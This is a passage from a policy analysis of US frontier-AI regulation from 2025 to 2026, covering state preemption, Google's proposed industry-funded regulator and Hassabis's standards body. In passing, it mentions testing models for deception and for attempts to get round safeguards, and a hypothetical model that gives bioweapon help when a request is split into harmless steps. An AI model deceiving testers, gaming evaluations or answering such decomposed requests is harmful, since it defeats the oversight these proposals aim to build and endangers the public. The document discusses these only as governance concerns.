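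| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | No state rules aimed specifically at model development for three years | Federal oversight of frontier developers, including audits |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Override of state AI laws | A duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models |

The Senate struck out the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium was broader than what Google had requested in its March comments, because it covered every state law on AI and automated decisions, whereas Google had concentrated on frontier models. In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) named Google, Meta and OpenAI among companies still pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. This is the reporters' description, not Google's, but it is consistent with Google's March comments.

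President Trump's call that November for one standard "instead of a patchwork" resembles Google's earlier warning of a "chaotic patchwork", but the similarity is weak evidence of Google's influence because the whole industry uses the word. Trump's December order could not preempt much by itself because, as Jung points out, only Congress has the authority to preempt state laws broadly. The order's main early success came in Colorado, where the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's xAI, not Google, had brought against the state's AI law, and a court blocked enforcement.

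The Great American AI Act better illustrates the choice Google now faces. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that it would freeze state laws for three years and force the most powerful labs to open up their models. Jung considers the preemption restrained, because states would keep their general laws and their rules on how people deploy and use AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but finds its preemption so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

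Part of the disagreement may come from where people draw the line between developing a model and deploying it. California requires a developer to publish a report about its model. A court could treat that as a rule about development, which the draft would freeze, or as a rule about deployment, which it would leave alone. Anthropic wants courts to resolve such doubts in favour of the states. The trade group TechNet welcomed the draft as a way to avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation", though its statement does not endorse every provision. Google's paper appeared the same month and does not mention the bill, so TechNet's welcome and a critic's charge that the bill favours Google do not show what the company thinks of its terms.

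In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the package as the FRONTIER Act, a proposed national framework for advanced AI, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). The Senate draft went further by letting the government stop a release, a decision the developer could challenge in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters expected the bill to cover three American companies, including Google. No existing state or federal safety law lets an agency block the release of a new Gemini model, and this power goes well beyond the voluntary evaluations that Google recommended in 2025.

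Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by late September. Democrats then won both chambers in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that the states may move faster than Congress, with Democrats now holding thirty governorships.

### What "ultimately" leaves to the states

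In its June 2026 paper, Google mentions its support for state initiatives, then claims broad agreement that the federal government "should ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" where national security is at stake. Google cites the federal government's unique role, its capabilities and its access to intelligence. The paper does not use the word "preemption".

The wording is much softer than in 2025. "Ultimately" sets no date, so the state laws could stand until Congress acts. "Lead" is weaker than "sole" because it leaves room for other jurisdictions to regulate too. Read this way, the sentence would allow California to keep enforcing SB 53 even after a federal law passes, as long as the federal government handled the most sensitive questions.

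But the paper also treats the risks of frontier AI as national security risks, and says that leading labs need a "unified framework" for safety, security, incident reporting and transparency, which are the subjects of the state laws. If "unified" means that one set of rules replaces the others, states could regulate very little about frontier models. Google also wants federal action on everyday AI, such as chatbots for children, but doesn't say whether states could set stricter rules there. This ambiguity is convenient for Google, which has to deal with both the California and federal governments.

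### The attorneys general's case

The most organised opposition to preemption comes from state attorneys general, who enforce state law. In November 2025, 36 of them, from both parties, signed a letter to Congress against it. California Attorney General Rob Bonta also wrote separately to congressional leaders, arguing that states can respond quickly to new technology and that their laws have often become models for federal ones. He pointed out that California is home to 32 of the 50 top AI companies despite its regulations, and asked that any federal law be "a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General, 2025). The following month, he added that state authorities are often the first to hear from consumers when something goes wrong (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

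Obernolte and Trahan argue in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that a clear national framework would protect Americans and support innovation. The best argument for federal rules is that Google sells essentially the same Gemini everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who can't vote there. State agencies also lack access to the classified information needed to judge whether a model really helps someone build a biological weapon.

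The point about classified information is strong, but it only justifies federal leadership on that kind of testing. It isn't a reason for California to stop requiring a company to publish its safety policy and keep to it. The complaint about a patchwork is also weaker than it was in March 2025, because the laws states have passed since then are so alike. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms in California, New York and Illinois, apart from the Illinois audit, so a developer can prepare much the same documents for all three states. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard.

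That could change, because Michigan and Massachusetts have bills of their own, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Two states could one day impose duties that a single model cannot satisfy. Congress could override state laws only where they really conflict. That would meet Google's stated concern about national security while keeping it subject to the audit in Illinois.

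## Hassabis's calls for international governance and the plan for an industry-funded regulator

In the summer of 2026, Google and Hassabis each proposed a new kind of American regulator that AI companies would fund and the federal government would supervise. Google published its version in June as corporate policy, and Hassabis published his in July as a personal essay. The two regulators would check different things, though commentators often treat the proposals as a single plan. Only Hassabis clearly wants his regulator to be able to keep an unsafe model off the market.

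### From a world body to an American one

Hassabis had been asking for international oversight for years. In 2023 he wanted a body like CERN, the physics laboratory that many governments fund together, to research AI safety. He thought a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites, might follow one day. In London in June 2025 he asked for smart international rules that could adapt as the technology changed. At Davos in January 2026 he said he would support a pause in AI development if every other company and country paused too. The next month, in New Delhi, he called for minimum standards.

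The later request, for minimum standards, was easier to meet because it needed only agreement on a few rules, while an inspection agency needs a treaty and access to laboratories in rival countries. The support for a pause had a demanding condition, because if a single company or country refused, the others would not have to pause.

In July, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States act first by setting up a Frontier AI Standards Body, which would lead to shared international standards. He argued that America had the economic and technical standing to begin, and that the technology was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it.

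He gave more immediate reasons in an interview for the Axios article *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He called recent AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots" and said that within 18 months such abilities, and worse ones, could be in open models that no government controls. He also pointed to the government's treatment of Anthropic. In June, an export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. Anthropic disabled the models and spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call". Google also had a commercial interest, since a future Gemini model could have faced the same treatment, and a review with a fixed time limit is much easier to plan for.

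### Two designs for a regulator

Both proposals build on the self-regulatory organisation. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that membership in such a body is compulsory, its rules have the force of law and the supervising agency can veto them. A member that disputes a penalty can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Thomas had proposed this structure for AI in April. He thinks Congress would never let a normal agency pay the roughly $1 million a year that he estimates good AI engineers cost.

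Google calls its version a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, and suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as a possible supervisor.

| | Google's FARO | Hassabis's Standards Body |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | At first, developers of models trained with 10²⁶ operations; later, a test of abilities | Labs whose models reach set scores on regularly updated benchmarks |
| What it checks | At first, whether the company followed its own safety framework; later, possibly the model | The model itself |
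| Before release | The company attests that it followed its framework | The company shares the model up to 30 days ahead |
| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives, in no stated proportion | An independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source representatives |
| Who sees the results | The FARO, in confidence | Not specified |
| When a model must pass | Possibly once technical standards exist | Once the tests have proved reliable |
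| Coordinated slowdown | Not mentioned | Possible "if deemed necessary" |

Google's starting threshold is ten times the EU's, and Google wants the FARO or a federal standards institute to replace that threshold promptly. Hassabis would use benchmarks from the start, which would cover a small but dangerous model. But a lab could avoid regulation by holding down its model's scores. Hassabis told Axios that labs would see the "frontier" label as a mark of prestige. The label may become less attractive once it brings legal duties.

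The larger difference is in what the regulator examines. Google wants annual "procedural" audits, in which an outside firm would read a standard set of documents, without testing the models, and judge whether the company had followed its published framework. For Google that would be the Frontier Safety Framework, under which an internal body decides how much risk is acceptable. The company could respond to the findings before the auditor completed the report.

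Hassabis wants the regulator's staff to test models for their abilities in cyber attacks and biology, and for deception and attempts to get round safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every three months. Labs would help design the tests at first, but the regulator would eventually write tests that no lab had seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes the period for handing over a model before release as "at least 30 days", but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days". Under his wording, a lab could hand over a model just two days before release.

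### A model with a hidden flaw

Suppose a new Gemini model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, refuses ordinary questions about biological weapons but gives expert help when a user splits the request into harmless-looking steps. Suppose also that Google's testers followed the company's framework in good faith and missed this.

In the FARO's early years, Google would truthfully attest that it had followed its framework, and the annual auditor would agree. The model would go on sale with the flaw. A government laboratory might find it first, because Google also wants AI labs to give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive fields. Google doesn't say what would happen if the government then objected. The FARO's rules would bind its members, so it could probably act against a company that skipped its procedures, but Google would have followed them. Only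 the later audits, which would examine the model itself, would be likely to reveal the problem.

Under Hassabis's plan, the testers would have a real chance of finding the flaw before release. During the voluntary stage, Google could ignore their findings or not submit the model at all. In the compulsory stage, the model would fail, and Google could not release it in the United States until it passed. The rule would not stop Google from selling the model in other countries or using it internally.

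Neither plan explains who would settle a dispute over a failed test. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of all such proposals. In his design, the self-regulatory organisation would order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the supervising agency would handle suspensions and large fines. He would also require models for internal use to pass the tests.

Hassabis's proposed regulator could ask all the leading American labs to slow down together, which would partly solve the problem with the condition he set at Davos. It could keep a Chinese model out of the American market, but it could not make a Chinese lab stop training.

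### Acceptance abroad

Google hopes other governments will automatically accept any model the FARO has verified. A Gemini model that passed in the United States could then go on sale in South Korea without a second review. Google would save time and money, and countries with few testers of their own would benefit from American expertise. In the fuller version that Thomas describes, each country would test its own companies' models and recognise the others' approvals. Hassabis is less specific and hopes the American framework will "spur the international community to reach a consensus".

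The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts that Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards. *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026), a digest of foreign press reports, quotes an analyst who worried that American tests would favour intelligence and industrial policy over privacy, reliability and liability.

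The EU has another reason to refuse. If it accepted the FARO's early verifications in place of the model reports it receives under the Code of Practice, it would be relying on a check of company paperwork, recorded in confidential reports that it might never see. Foreign governments also have a good reason not to depend on a regulator that answers to the US government, which cut their citizens off from Anthropic's models overnight.

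Walker replies that the two efforts can proceed in parallel. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), he said that most leading AI companies are American, so a standard that works for them could attract other countries later. Kahn cites a precedent in medicine, where regulators in many countries rely heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration. He adds that a market rule would not apply to a model that a government built for its own military. An agency with inspectors, as Hassabis suggested in 2023, might cover such a model if governments agreed to let the inspectors in.

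### Who would control the regulator

Critics most often fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, and they can point to FINRA's record. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerage firms over investors, and that a former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, thinks some large firms find its fines cheaper than compliance. The consultancy SLCG found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved FINRA's "restricted" label in the label's first year, but FINRA had applied it to none. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were paid before the 2008 financial crisis, by the companies whose debt they rated.

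Thomas replies that careful design can limit capture. He wants independent members to outnumber industry members on the board, as they do at FINRA by 12 to 10. He would fund the regulator through a charge on computing providers so that no single lab could threaten its budget. He also expects rivalry to help, since each company wants the regulator to scrutinize its competitors.

The argument from rivalry works only for rules that burden some companies more than others. If a longer review delayed all releases by a month, every lab would want it shortened, and no competitor would defend it. An independent majority is necessary for such cases, but FINRA already has one and still attracts these complaints. The Council on Foreign Relations would go further and bar AI companies from funding whoever defines "safe".

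Smaller companies have a different worry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models are below the frontier, and Thomas thinks the cost of membership would be trivial compared with that of frontier computing. These points address the concern for most small firms, but a company about to cross the threshold would still have to obey rules its larger rivals had helped write. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency set the threshold. Hassabis would leave it to the Standards Body, and Google would allow the FARO to write it.

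Frazier raised the same objection with Walker, asking whether the FARO might give big companies a protective "moat". Walker said Congress should learn from the boards and incentives of earlier bodies, and returned to the need for technical experts. He proposed no specific protection for competitors.

The Constitution also limits how closely Congress could copy FINRA. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, explains that Congress can't give a private body coercive power without government supervision. A federal appeals court found in 2024 that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had reviewed the case. A body that could block a Gemini release would need similar supervision, and the reviews and appeals would remove some of the speed that made self-regulation attractive. The SEC's supervision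 of stockbroking began in the 1930s with reserve powers, which its chairman compared to a shotgun behind the door, and Congress greatly expanded those powers in 1975.

Frazier proposes several small bodies, one for each kind of risk, each under an agency that knows the field. Coercive decisions would stay with the government or take effect only after government review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. Thomas doubts that such an agency would be independent, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He expects a private board to be better protected because the president can't dismiss it.

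That is a serious argument for a private board, but only if the board has legal power. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but that "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones was essential. Hassabis makes that step conditional on the tests working well, but he gives no date and doesn't say who would decide whether they do.

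### From testing agreements to the White House Accord

Some federal testing had begun before either proposal. In May 2026 Google DeepMind reached a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models. Microsoft and xAI took part in the same programme. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies decide for each release whether to give access to their models, and do so under non-disclosure agreements. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months in the job.

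President Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set out a voluntary review system and early government access to models with sensitive abilities. Google supported the early access. But export controls on Anthropic's models the same month showed that the government could stop a frontier model even without a safety law granting that power.

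Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then helped develop a plan for an independent regulator under the SEC, and the White House was reviewing the plan in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It broadly matched Hassabis's own plan, which he was due to lobby for in Washington the following week. He had told Axios he wanted the new body working before the end of the year. Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled without enough support inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

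Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a standards body without the government. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea.

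This plan copies FINRA's industry funding and rule-writing but leaves out the SEC's oversight. No agency could veto a weak rule or punish the body for failing to enforce its rules, and a lab that disliked a result could leave. Gomez's "cartel" charge is also stronger against this plan. Thomas thinks AI companies need an antitrust exception to coordinate on safety, and the three companies would be agreeing on release standards without a statute that gives them that exception.

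The Straits Times reported that Hassabis also supported Amodei's call on 12 September for slower AI development. Trump dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes". On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU asked for international oversight of frontier AI.

On 29 September Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Pichai compared these measures to the financial controls in large corporations. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (IANS, 2026) reports that it creates neither enforceable standards nor a regulator. Basu (2026), in *Trump's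 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Amodei called it only "a start".

For Google, the Accord's most significant promise is the external auditor, because Google's own framework lacks one. The Accord is otherwise closer to the FARO's early stage than to Hassabis's plan. Its auditors would check whether a company's controls work, but no outside body would have to approve a model before release.

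In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Clayton knows the FINRA model as a former chair of the SEC, which supervises FINRA. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter later that month, according to Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its officials have met Google and the other signatories and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Under the Accord alone, the companies' promise to meet that deadline is not legally binding.
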